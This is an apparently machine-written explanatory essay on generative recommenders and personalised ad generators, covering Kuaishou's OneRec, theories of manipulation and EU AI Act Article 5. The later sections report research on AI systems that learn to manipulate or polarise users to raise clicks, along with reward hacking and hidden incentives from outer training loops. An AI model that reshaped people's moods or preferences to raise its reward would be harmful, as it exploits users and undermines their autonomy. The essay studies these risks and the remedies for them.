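# Generative models tailored to individual users' reactions: manipulation, consent, detection and disclosure

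## From choosing content to generating it for one viewer

A recommender system is software that decides which posts, videos, products or advertisements to show a person, usually by predicting how that person will react to each one. With generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, a company can instead make a new item for the viewer or alter an existing one. It can then keep changing the item until it gets the reaction it wants, such as a click, a longer visit, a purchase or an emotion. These systems grew out of ordinary recommenders. How much power their content has over people, when its use is manipulative and whether anyone can detect it all depend on how the systems work.

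The *operator* is the company, advertiser, campaign or researcher that sets the system's objective. The *target reaction* is the response the operator wants the content to produce. A *reaction signal* is any measured response used as feedback, such as a click, watch time, a rating, a facial expression or a brain recording.

### The recommender loop

In documentation for the code behind its "For You" feed, the social network X (2026) describes the loop step by step. When a user opens the feed, the system fetches a log of what that user recently liked, replied to and shared. It gathers candidate posts from the accounts the user follows and from the platform at large, where a retrieval model converts the user and every post into lists of numbers and picks the posts that match the user best. Filters remove duplicates, stale posts, posts from blocked accounts and posts the user has already seen.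 A neural network then estimates, for each remaining post, the probability of fifteen different actions, among them liking, replying, lingering, following the author, muting the author and reporting the post. The system combines them into one number:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. After some adjustments, for example to stop one author from filling the feed, the system shows the few posts with the highest scores. It then logs what the user does next and uses that log in the next round of predictions.

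The operator targets a reaction by setting the weights. If most of the weight goes on lingering, the same posts, with the same predictions, appear in a different order. How X sets its priorities is less certain than the formula suggests. PPC Land (2026) reported the release of the code in January 2026, but the release was partial, and the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI questioned in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* whether it would bring much clarity.

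People make the posts that this loop selects from. They also watch what performs well and make more of it, so the catalogue drifts towards whatever the ranking rewards, but only as fast as people can make new posts.

### Replacing the catalogue with a generator

*NextAds* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a vision for personalised video advertising, expresses the difference between choosing and generating a video in symbols. Let U(*v* | *u*, *p*, *c*) be the value to the advertiser of showing video *v* to user *u*, for product *p*, in context *c*. A conventional system picks the *v* with the highest U from a finite pool of finished videos. A generative system looks for the highest U in the space of all possible videos. That space includes the pool, so by definition the best possible video is at least as good as the best one in the pool, but a real generator may not be able to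 find it.

Generation also changes how soon viewers' reactions can be used. Xu and colleagues point out that reactions to finished ads can only inform the next round of production. A generator can use them to change the next showing. A system that shows content, measures the reaction and uses it to alter what it shows next is a *closed loop*, and here the loop changes the content itself.

Advertisers took a first step in this direction long before modern generative models. In November 2009 Google bought Teracent. *Google Nabs Teracent to Improve Display Ads* (Boulton, 2009) reported that the company's software used machine learning to pick among thousands of images, products, messages and colours for a display ad. According to Google's announcement, which Search Engine Land quoted, the choice could depend on location, language, the content of the website, the time of day and the past performance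 of different ads. A template with five slots and ten options for each gives 100,000 possible ads, all assembled from parts that a designer had made.

*Generative Recommendation* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) dropped that restriction. Its proposed system, GeneRec, keeps the ordinary loop and adds a second one between the user and an AI generator. An "AI editor" alters existing items, such as by restyling a short video or cutting it into clips with different themes for different people, and an "AI creator" makes new items from scratch. Users can say in plain language what they want, and the system infers the rest from their clicks. Generated items either compete with human-made ones in the ranking or bypass it and go directly to the user. They can bypass it when the user has asked for generated content or has rejected human-made items many times, so a person could start receiving personalized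 videos without requesting them. The proposal includes watermarks to identify generated items. It also suggests deleting the items once the user has viewed them, to prevent reuse in the wrong context, but this would leave outsiders with nothing to inspect.

By 2025 video generators had become good enough for Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, to make the argument much more bluntly. In a post reproduced in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame*, he called the existing arrangement, in which creators learn what people like and algorithms learn whom to show it to, a "very, very poor optimizer". A model such as Google's Veo 3 generates video with a neural network, which engineers can adjust towards any measurable goal by gradient descent, computing which small change to each of the network's internal numbers would improve the score. An operator can therefore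 "take arbitrary objectives, and crush them with gradient descent". His examples were engagement, pupil dilation and clicks on ads. He thought that repeatedly rewriting the prompts, without changing the model, might already be strong enough.

This argument has a gap. Although the generator is differentiable, nobody can compute how a person's watch time would change with each pixel. The operator has to either replace the viewer with a *reward model*, which is trained to predict how well content will score, or estimate which changes help by running a great many trials on real people. Either way, the optimiser is limited by the information it has about the viewer.

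### A worked example

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose one viewer's reactions to all possible items follow a standard normal distribution, so that the average item scores 0 and about two thirds of items fall within one standard deviation of it. An operator that knew every reaction in advance would show the item with the highest score. On average, the best of 1,000 random items scores about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.86. Making the catalogue a thousand times larger therefore adds only about 1.6 standard deviations. Returns diminish steeply because the maximum grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of items.

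In practice the operator has only a predictor. Let ρ be the correlation between predicted and true reaction, and let the two be jointly normal. An item with a predicted score of *s* then has an expected true score of ρ*s*, and the item with the highest prediction brings, on average:

expected reaction = ρ × (expected maximum of N standard normal draws)

With a correlation of 0.5, the gain halves.

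| Items to choose from | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 1.15 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 2.43 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.43 | 3.65 | 4.86 |

Starting from 1,000 items and a correlation of 0.5, raising the correlation to 0.75 has the same effect as multiplying the number of items by a thousand. Both give 2.43 standard deviations. The two improvements also reinforce each other. The better predictor adds 0.8 standard deviations when there are 1,000 items and 1.2 when there are a million. By supplying many items cheaply, a generator makes knowledge of the viewer more valuable.

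The example overstates the operator's gain in two ways. It treats the items as independent, but a million variants of one clip are mostly near-copies and count as far fewer. It also holds ρ constant, although a predictor trained on ordinary videos may fail on the strange ones that an intensive search finds. In another respect the example understates the gain, because a good generator can aim for the promising region from the start instead of drawing at random.

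### "Generative" recommenders that generate no media

Some evidence on both factors comes from generative recommenders, a name that can confuse because not all of them generate content. *Toward Holistic Evaluation of Recommender Systems Powered by Generative Models* (Deldjoo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that some directly produce item identifiers, while others compose open-ended text, images or video. The best-documented identifier system is OneRec, at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou.

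The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that gives each video three codes, from coarse to fine, that summarise its content and the kind of people who watch it. A model reads a user's history and writes out three codes, much as a chatbot writes words. A lookup then turns the codes into an existing video, so OneRec is a new way of choosing content rather than generating it. With 8,192 possible values per code, one of the sizes the team tested, there are about 550 billion combinations and only billions of videos, so most combinations match no video, and the team treats those as errors. At one stage of training, fewer than half of the outputs were valid, and the team added a reward that raised the share to 95%.

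Its live test ran for a week on 5% of traffic in Kuaishou's two main feeds, which have 400 million daily users. The company counts a 0.1% change as significant. The generator alone roughly matched the old recommender on time spent in the app, which rose by 0.01% in one feed and 0.06% in the other, but likes fell by 2% or more. When a reward model picked among the generator's suggestions, time in the app rose by 0.54% and 1.24%, and likes also rose. Nearly all of the gain came from using a good predictor to choose among the suggestions.

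The same team varied the number of candidates searched per request. Without reward training, time in the app was 0.10% below the old system's with 32 candidates, 1.11% above it with 128 and 1.66% above it with 512, so the gains flattened, as expected. These trials rewarded only predicted viewing, and people watched 4% to 16% fewer videos. One comparison showed the weakness of a constant ρ in a live product. A change in training raised the *predicted* viewing rate by 5.6%, but the actual gain in app time barely moved, from 1.51% to 1.56%. The team blames slight "reward hacking", where a model learns to raise its score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

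Later Kuaishou tests isolate the effect of the predictor. In *SWIM* (2026), engineers replaced only the model that picks the winning list and kept the generator, which assembled about 70 candidate lists from 60 videos. Time in the app rose by 0.35% (95% confidence interval 0.27% to 0.42%). *PROMISE* (2026) describes better scoring during the search itself, which raised total usage time by 0.12% in one app and 0.13% in another. These are small percentages of a very large number of hours, and engineers achieved them without making new videos.

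The approach has spread within the company. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a test in which generative retrieval supplied 57% of everything users saw on Kwai Brazil, one of the company's apps abroad. The approach depends on a catalogue of videos, but it can reduce the views that new ones receive. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) records that, with OneRec's successor, views of newly uploaded videos fell by 45% in the main feed and 37% in the other.

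### Three ways to adapt what a generator makes

When a system generates new media, the simplest way to fit it to a target reaction is to produce several versions, score them with a reward model or a live test, and show the highest-scoring one. This leaves the generator unchanged. The operator pays to generate every discarded version, and the table above shows what it gains in return.

Another way is to give the generator information about the viewer, so that its first attempt suits them better. In the design by Xu and colleagues, a stored profile holds the user's interests, preferred style (such as humorous or informative), implicit needs and decision habits, such as price sensitivity. A planning agent uses the profile to choose which product features to stress and what story to tell, then writes a storyboard. Later ads can build on earlier ones, first suggesting a need and only afterwards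 urging a purchase. Xu and colleagues built demonstrations with GPT-4o and Sora 2, partly for simulated users, so the demonstrations illustrate what is feasible but provide little evidence of the effect on real buyers.

The third is to train the generator on the reward, which changes its weights. OneRec's procedure is typical even though its outputs are codes. For a given user the model produces a group of outputs, and the reward model gives each a score *r*. The training program computes

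advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

and adjusts the weights so that outputs above the group's average become more likely and those below it less so. Training of this kind does in advance some of the work that selection would otherwise do at the moment of showing. In OneRec's trials it added 0.49 percentage points of app time when the system chose among 32 candidates, 0.38 with 128 and only 0.09 with 512.

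*Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system, also at Kuaishou, that combines profile and reward. Its recommender predicts codes for a user's interests, as OneRec does, but separates codes for content from codes for style, rhythm and atmosphere. A language model turns the codes and details of the product on sale into a shot-by-shot script, and three AI agents plan the pictures, sound and effects. Training optimizes mainly for user feedback, with quality and fit with the predicted interests as constraints. In live tests, the system's best result was a 1.87% increase in advertising revenue over a strong recommender that retrieved finished videos, but revenue does not measure how the ads affected the people who saw them.

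### Average audience, group and individual

None of these techniques is personal in itself. A company can train a generator on the clicks of millions of people without giving it any data about the person watching. This is *aggregate optimisation*, in which everyone gets content fitted to the average response. In *group tailoring*, the operator makes content for a segment of people who share traits or habits. *Individual tailoring* uses data about the one person who will see the result.

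Suppose 25% of the variance in the invented viewer's reactions comes from tastes that everybody shares. A perfect model of the average audience would then correlate 0.5 with her reactions, since the correlation is the square root of the share of variance explained. If another 31% comes from tastes she shares with people of her age and habits, a perfect model of her group would reach 0.75. The operator would need data about her to go higher and reach the right-hand column of the table. The benefit of individual tailoring therefore depends on how much of a reaction is peculiar to the person, and on whether the available data reveal it. If most of the variance came from tastes common to everyone, a generator trained on average clicks would already have most of the power it could have.

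The levels of tailoring can overlap in real systems. Teracent's ads were tailored to groups at most, because its signals, such as place, language and hour, described situations that many people shared. The Kuaishou video system predicts interests from each user's own history, but to save computation it stores finished videos under the codes that prompted them, so two viewers with the same predicted codes can receive the same ad.

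## When tailoring counts as manipulation

Writers on manipulation usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons to weigh, and from coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, and the same ad can be manipulative under one definition but not under another.

Suppose a man who lives alone is scrolling through videos at one in the morning. A phone company's ad shows him a price and a coverage map, and he scrolls past it in under a second. The ad system generates a new version for the next showing, then another, each time building on whichever version held him longest. In the ninth, a woman looks into the camera and says quietly that she was hoping someone would ring tonight. He stops scrolling and watches to the end. The marketing team had set only one target reaction, seconds watched, and the system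 arrived at an ad about loneliness by trial and error, without anyone at the company asking for one.

### Influence that the viewer does not see

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. An influence is hidden if the person is not conscious of it, or if it defeats assumptions that people can usually rely on. Manipulators typically exploit a weakness and target a particular person, but neither is necessary. An ad that plays on loneliness and runs unchanged for everybody could still be manipulative. Closer targeting makes the influence more effective and therefore more worrying.

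Two groups of friends illustrate the definition. The first openly tempts a woman who ought not to drink by showing her martinis. The second knows she worries about her weight and posts articles about the calories in alcohol, hoping she will see them and stay sober. Susser and colleagues count only the articles as manipulation, because the woman can recognize the temptation and resist it, but when she reads the articles she believes she is making up her own mind. Staying sober is the better decision for her, so on this view people can be manipulated for their own good.

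The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that anyone can specify how much of an influence must be hidden for it to count as manipulation, since governments print graphic warnings on cigarette packets without explaining the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that the warnings aren't hidden influence, because a smoker can guess roughly why the picture is there and what it is meant to do. If the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the warnings so that smokers would turn to drink, that guess would be wrong and the influence would be hidden.

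The man with the phone knows that he is watching an ad and that the company wants his money. But he probably assumes that other people see the same ad, and he has no reason to suspect that eight earlier versions failed on him. The influence is therefore hidden, at least until such ads are so common that everyone expects them.

Susser and colleagues discuss a close parallel from 2017, when an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about identifying moments when teenagers as young as fourteen felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure". Facebook called the report misleading and denied that it offered tools to target ads this way. Susser and colleagues consider the practice plainly manipulative but leave open whether Facebook engaged in it. They are more lenient about Uber, which told drivers who tried to log off that they were, say, $10 short of earning $330. The pressure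 was obvious and much the same for everyone. They think it would be worrying if the app secretly matched those goals to a driver's unpaid bills. A system that keeps adjusting to a user's reactions could find that kind of timing without anyone looking for it.

But Susser and colleagues also require that someone intends the influence to be hidden. The phone company's staff had no such intention, since they do not even know that their ad is about loneliness. Susser and colleagues have a wider category, "manipulative practices", for strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Whether the ad belongs in it depends on what a marketing team ought to know about generators that learn from watch time.

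### If the ad carries a label

The ad could include a line saying that software made this version for him from his viewing history. If manipulation must be hidden, a full enough disclosure would end the manipulation. Susser and colleagues accept this consequence. In their view, someone who recognises a blatant guilt trip either cannot resist it, in which case it is coercion, or can resist it and gives in to a bad reason.

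Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, disagrees that manipulation has to be hidden. In his counterexample, a marketing expert called Zaire keeps seeing ads for baby products online as she nears thirty. She has not planned to have children, knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she begins to have doubts anyway. Klenk thinks the marketers manipulate her openly.

He also has an argument that does not depend on intuitions about Zaire. If manipulation has to be hidden, a scheme stops being manipulation when its target happens to see through it, even though the schemer has done exactly the same thing. Potential victims would then share responsibility for staying alert, and governments could teach the public to spot tricks instead of restraining the companies that use them. Susser and colleagues judge the practice rather than its success, so they can still call a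 scheme manipulative when its target sees through it. Their approach does not resolve the case of Zaire, however, because her knowledge gives her little protection. Zaire is an invented character, and experiments are needed to show how well knowledge protects real people.

A label may also reveal very little. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks whether manipulation must hide the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or how the message was produced. The label on the phone ad discloses only how the ad was produced. It does not mention loneliness, and the company could not add that because nobody there knows loneliness plays a part.

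### Going around a person's reason

Other philosophers look at how an influence works, whether or not the person can see it. For Sunstein, an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. The philosopher Robert Noggle argues that, ideally, beliefs are true, desires are for things a person has reason to want, and emotions fit the situation. On his account, a manipulator moves one of these away from its ideal. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's account the most significant recent attempt to define manipulation.

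The phone ad fits Noggle's pattern well. It also resembles making someone feel bad about herself and presenting a choice as the remedy, one of the everyday tactics listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*. The man's loneliness may be a good reason to call his sister, but not to change his phone plan, because he can already call her on the phone he has.

As general tests, however, these ideas classify too many things as manipulation and miss others. People believe a reliable friend without deliberating, but as Klenk points out, such ordinary testimony is not manipulative. Conversely, peer pressure and charm can manipulate people without bypassing their reason. Noggle's account has the advantage of distinguishing a fitting fear from an inflated one, but it requires an agent who intends the distortion, and no one at the phone company does.

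### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own definition avoids this requirement by asking what the manipulator ignores. In Klenk's 2021 version, M aims to manipulate S if and only if two things are true:

- M aims for S to do, think or feel something by means of some method.
- M disregards whether that method reveals to S whatever reasons S may have to do, think or feel it.

A manipulator in this sense does not have to lie or wish anyone harm. He uses what works, and would have used it even if it showed the other person nothing relevant. Parents often treat small children this way. Klenk accepts that this makes them manipulators, because his definition does not require manipulation to be wrong and he thinks it is often permissible.

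His 2024 paper applies the idea to automated systems. Some web-design tools run A/B tests, which show different versions of a page to different visitors, and then adopt the winner automatically. If the winning page contains a deceptive trick, the site's owner has acted manipulatively through indifference, without planning the trick or perhaps even noticing it. The phone company's tool is similar, but a generator replaces the designer, and its reward doesn't depend on whether the man learns anything about phone plans.

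To detect indifference in practice, Klenk suggests comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons. A phone plan ad with that aim would give the price, the coverage where the man lives and the length of the contract, so it would look much like the first version, which he skipped.

Plenty of ordinary advertising would fail the same comparison. Advertisers use jingles and celebrity endorsements because they work, and Klenk describes recommenders that aim only to hold attention as manipulative. He concedes that generative AI might count as necessarily manipulative, which would make the term useless for telling good uses from bad. His definition explains how a company can manipulate someone without meaning to, but it gives no reason to think the ninth version of the phone ad is worse than a sentimental billboard.

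### When no human intends the effect

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) divide the concept of manipulation into four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) instead of settling on one definition. This lets us examine a system even if nobody behind it planned to manipulate anyone.

A system has an *incentive* to do something if doing it raises the system's reward in training. Researchers can check for one by drawing a causal influence diagram, which connects the system's decisions to the things they affect and to the reward. If a path from decision to reward runs through some variable, the system has an incentive to control that variable. In the phone case, one path runs from the choice of video to the man's mood, then to his watch time, and then to the reward. The system therefore has an incentive to alter his mood, although with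 too little data or training it might never do so.

*Intent* is meant to identify systems that reliably act on such incentives. For Carroll and colleagues, a system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect an objective, rather than hitting on that behaviour by chance. This does not require the software to have a mind. There is no agreed way to measure intent, but one promising approach is to check whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. If the man started to linger on noisy dinner parties and the system switched to those, it had not been using the lonely voice by chance. A sad video that the system produced once, while trying things at random, would fail this test even if it upset him just as much.

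The paper largely agrees with Susser about *covertness*. It calls an influence persuasion when a person knows about it and meaningfully assents, and coercion when the person knows about it and does not assent. Zaire's case fits this scheme awkwardly, because she does not assent to the baby ads but nobody has taken any option away from her.

Judging *harm* means comparing the man after the ad with the man as he would otherwise have been. It is unclear whether "otherwise" means with a random ad, a different app or no app. People also disagree about which changes are bad, particularly changes in what a person wants.

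The phone ad has the incentive and probably the intent, and it is certainly covert, even though no human planned the effect. Whether it does harm is uncertain. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for what such a system does. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024) argue in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* that operators can create the incentive without noticing. They warn that platforms that optimise for engagement may reward generative models for "rage-bait", content designed to make people angry.

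### The feedback loop as the definition

Manipulation can also be defined by a feedback loop, which is easier to observe from outside than intentions or reasons. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) defines the AI Manipulation Problem as a closed loop in which an AI system exerts targeted influence on one person, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats these steps to achieve its objective as well as it can.

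Rosenberg would ban real-time loops in which AI agents optimise their persuasive effect on people. He compares such a loop to a thermostat, with the person in place of the house. In his main example, a man in a coffeehouse wears AI glasses that add two simulated customers at the next table, who chat about how happy they are with their new car. The glasses track his gaze, pupils and breathing, and when he shows interest at a mention of the engine, the couple talk more about performance.

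The phone ad goes through all four steps, but over several showings rather than within one conversation, so a ban on "real-time" loops might not apply to it. The definition is also both too broad and too narrow. An AI tutor that sees a pupil frown and explains the point again is running the same loop, and most people would want it to. If a reward model had instead predicted from the man's profile that the ninth version would work, and the system had shown him that version first, he would have seen the same video for the same purpose without any loop. A loop is a powerful way to discover someone's weak points, which is a good reason to regulate it, but its presence does not determine whether the resulting influence is wrong. Rosenberg also thinks that such loops could become the most effective form of targeted manipulation ever developed, but he supports this forecast with scenarios, not measurements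 of persuasion.

### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

If the ad does wrong the man, the wrong could lie in how it influenced him or in what happened to him afterwards. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues call these process harm and outcome harm in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). Process harm damages a person's autonomy or the integrity of his thinking, and on their view only manipulation causes it. Outcome harm can also follow from honest persuasion. For example, good advice might persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal, without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

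Process harm and outcome harm can also occur separately in the phone case. If the lonely voice leads the man to a plan cheaper than his old one, he may suffer process harm and still save money. If a sober price comparison leads him to a contract that he cannot afford after losing his job, he suffers only outcome harm.

El-Sayed's team, which included Susser, focuses on the process partly because outcomes vary widely between people. Encouragement to count calories can help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Inspecting what a model writes is also easier than tracing its effects on everyone who reads it.

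Even if the man would have bought the same plan anyway, he may have suffered a process harm. Susser and colleagues argue that people want to make their own choices, not just to end up with good ones. They cite the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to pick his own furniture even if a decorator would do it better. This account of what people value is plausible but has little empirical support so far. Klenk notes that empirical work has not yet corroborated the widespread assumption that manipulation damages autonomy.

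### The case for tailoring

Everyone who communicates well adapts to the audience. Teachers rephrase explanations, doctors choose words to suit the patient, and people dress up for job interviews, all without manipulating anybody. El-Sayed and colleagues see "little inherent process harm" in personalisation. Someone with a history of burnout, for example, should hear the reasons for taking a break that apply to them. In El-Sayed and colleagues' scheme, an argument does not count as rational persuasion if the listener cannot follow its language or jargon, so respectful influence requires some tailoring.

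This is right, so a definition of manipulation should not count all individual tailoring as manipulative. Whether tailoring is manipulative depends on which feature of the person the message adapts to. An explanation that fits what a man understands helps him judge it, whereas the phone company's system fitted its ad to what he could not scroll past. El-Sayed and colleagues make a similar distinction when they warn that personalisation makes manipulative strategies more effective, for instance when a fear-based message reaches someone prone to anxiety.

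A good salesperson also watches the customer's face and adjusts. Rosenberg replies that the customer can read the salesperson in return, but can learn nothing from a generated character's expression. The system can also present a new face each time while keeping its record of what worked, so the user may think they are meeting a series of strangers.

Defenders of advertising say that people learn from it what is for sale, and that better-informed buyers help supply meet demand. Tailoring could make ads more useful in this way. The man may be paying twice as much as he needs to, and may look at the price only if the ad has a sentimental opening. Whether this defence succeeds depends on what the operator rewards its generator for. An operator that rewarded it for customers who were still satisfied after six months would have some claim to be serving them. A reward based on seconds watched gives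 the operator almost no evidence of whether the man is better off.

People also seek out emotional effects, as when they pay to see films that make them cry. El-Sayed and colleagues describe widespread demand for persuasive techniques in weight management and educational coaching, and Carroll and colleagues say that someone could ask a recommender to influence him to learn more mathematics. If the lonely man had asked for videos that feel like company, the woman's voice might be what he wanted. But his request would not cover using that comfort to sell him a phone plan. Even an explicit request might not remove the wrong, depending on what he understood when he made it.

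### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

European law has its own definition. As adopted in 2024, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits companies from selling, deploying or using an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, which work beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
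- As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) is a separate ban that applies regardless of the technique used. According to a summary by the disability-services network EPR, it covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific socio-economic situation in order to distort behaviour. It also requires significant harm.

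In the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques, the word "purposefully" suggests that manipulation must be intentional, while "or the effect" suggests that it need not be. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even without intent to manipulate. On that reading, the law is wider than Susser's definition on intent, which his definition requires. It is much narrower than both his and Klenk's on harm, because neither definition requires manipulation to cause any further harm.

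The AI Act's prohibitions began to apply on 2 February 2025 (Inside Privacy, *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). Two days later, the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025); a later version is dated 29 July 2025. The guidelines provide legal explanations and practical examples, but they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (LexisNexis, *Commission issues Guidelines on prohibited AI practices under AI Act*). Since August 2025, companies that break these prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

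The phone ad would probably fall outside the Act's ban on harmful manipulation. It is not subliminal, because the man sees and hears all of it, though a face that flashed by too quickly for him to notice could be. The ad could still count as manipulative or deceptive, which would be easier to argue if the marketing team had asked for an ad that played on loneliness, or if the ad led him to believe that a real woman was waiting for his call. The Act's preamble supports the company by stating that common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

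The harm condition is a larger obstacle. Twenty seconds of viewing is not significant harm, and an ordinary phone contract probably isn't either. Serious debt might qualify, as might weeks of lost sleep that made him ill. Article 5(1)(b) also does not list loneliness as a vulnerability. A lawyer would have to connect it to one that is listed, such as age or disability, for example if the system exploited the isolation of an 85-year-old or of a man whose depression amounts to a disability.

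Under Article 5(1)(a), a regulator would also have to establish that the viewer would have decided differently without the ad. The operator's logs could help, because they would record that eight versions failed to hold his attention and whether he bought anything only after the ninth. The regulator would also need the videos to see what had changed between versions.

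## Formal models and simulations of systems rewarded by user reactions

The phone company's system found an ad that worked on a man who was already lonely. A system can also get more clicks or watch time by changing a person so that they respond better to what it shows later. This incentive arises when the system maximizes its total reward over time, even if nobody programs it to change people.

### A toy case

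Suppose a platform earns one point per click and has two kinds of content. A user clicks on content A with probability 0.5, however often she sees it. She clicks on content B with probability 0.3 the first time she sees it, but seeing it once makes her like it more, and after that she clicks with probability 0.9.

A *myopic* system, which maximises the chance of a click in the current round, shows A because the user clicks on it with probability 0.5, compared with 0.3 initially for B. It averages 5.0 clicks over ten rounds. A system that maximises total clicks over the ten rounds shows B every time and averages 0.3 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.4 clicks. It changes the user's tastes because she then clicks more, although its objective does not include them.

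In general, let θₜ be the user's state in round *t*, meaning anything that affects her reactions, such as tastes, beliefs or mood. The system takes an action *a*ₜ and receives a reward *R*(θₜ, *a*ₜ). The user then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on her old state and on the action. Over a horizon of *H* rounds, the system maximises the expected value of

*R*(θ₀, *a*₀) + *R*(θ₁, *a*₁) + … + *R*(θ_H−1, *a*_H−1)

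A myopic system has *H* = 1, so its calculation leaves out the effect of its action on the next state. With a longer horizon, the first action affects every later term. In the toy case, two rounds are enough for B to win, by 1.2 clicks to 1.0.

A myopic system has no reason to give up immediate reward to change the user, but the change can still happen. Recommenders often show some items at random to learn about them. If the myopic system showed B by chance in 5% of rounds, about 40% of users would have seen it within ten rounds. For those users, B would now be the better choice even in the short term, so the system would keep showing it.

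A generator adds actions to the list. It might produce a B that no human had thought of, which would strengthen the incentive to change the user. It might also produce something she would click on 90% of the time without being changed, in which case changing her would gain nothing.

### Learners that were supposed to be short-sighted

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether training systems only on immediate reactions avoids the problem. It calls an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner behaves as though it did not.

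The test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. By cooperating, the agent loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. An agent trained only on the current reward should therefore defect, and agents trained in the ordinary way almost always did.

The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies their settings. Learners that happened to cooperate tended to score higher, so they were copied more often. Populations often ended up cooperating, although each learner's own training still ignored future rewards. Q-learning, another common method, failed in three of five runs without any outer loop, because it credited the current move with rewards from the previous one, which was usually the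 same move.

A company can create an outer loop without meaning to. If it trains recommenders to predict the next click but keeps whichever version does best in a week-long live test, like the ones at Kuaishou, it may select for versions that change users during that week.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing an article increased the user's interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article came back more often. With the outer loop, predictions became accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users shifted faster. Among equally accurate learners, however, the outer loop increased these shifts only for learners that were right more than 60% of the time, and reduced them for less accurate ones.

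The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner that changes its users leaves before it can benefit from the change. It mostly worked in the prisoner's dilemma but failed on the simulated news site. It also assumes that the copies do not affect one another, which is hard to guarantee on a platform where users talk to each other.

### Polarising users first and pleasing them later

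Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, gave a more exact definition of the behaviour to look for. A recommender exploits *user tampering* if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended had it been trained the same way in a world where recommendations could not change preferences. In the toy case, B would stay at 0.3 in such a world, and a long-horizon system would show A.

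Kasirzadeh and Evans then trained a recommender by Q-learning on five simulated users. Each user received 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user, for example, started with a 0.4 probability of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 probability for a centrist or right-wing one. Articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's articles afterwards, up to a probability of 0.75. They took this effect, in a much simplified form, from research on social media users.

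With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing articles to identify the kind of user. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, which got few clicks but pushed the user further left. In the second half it showed left-wing articles, which the user then clicked on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed the centrist user, whose preferences it could not change, the articles he already liked. It used the same strategy on users it had not encountered in training.

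A much cruder recommender earned about as much reward. It chose at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever source had done best. Tampering therefore brought little extra reward, yet repeated training kept producing tampering strategies. An operator might be able to give them up without losing much reward, although the crude recommender's random choices also polarised some users by accident, and part of its reward may have come from that.

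Kasirzadeh and Evans looked for a remedy in research on reward tampering, where a system interferes with the calculation of its own reward. Several remedies in that research assume that the hidden quantity to be protected doesn't influence what the system observes. A recommender can't meet this condition, because it learns from users' clicks, which their opinions affect. Another remedy would reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original preferences, instead of for actual clicks. But this would require a good enough model, and a user who became interested in politics on her own would keep getting recommendations based on her original preferences.

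### Estimating a shift and penalising it

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate how people's preferences would have changed on their own. Their method trains a neural network on ordinary logs of what a platform offered and what people chose, so that it can infer a user's current preferences and predict later ones. The operator can then simulate how a new recommender would change the same users' preferences before releasing it.

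The researchers judge the change by comparing it with two "safe" alternatives. In one, preferences stay as they were at the start, and in the other they develop as they would under random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. The penalised system earns reward for engagement under the user's current preferences, plus the engagement the same items would have received under each alternative.

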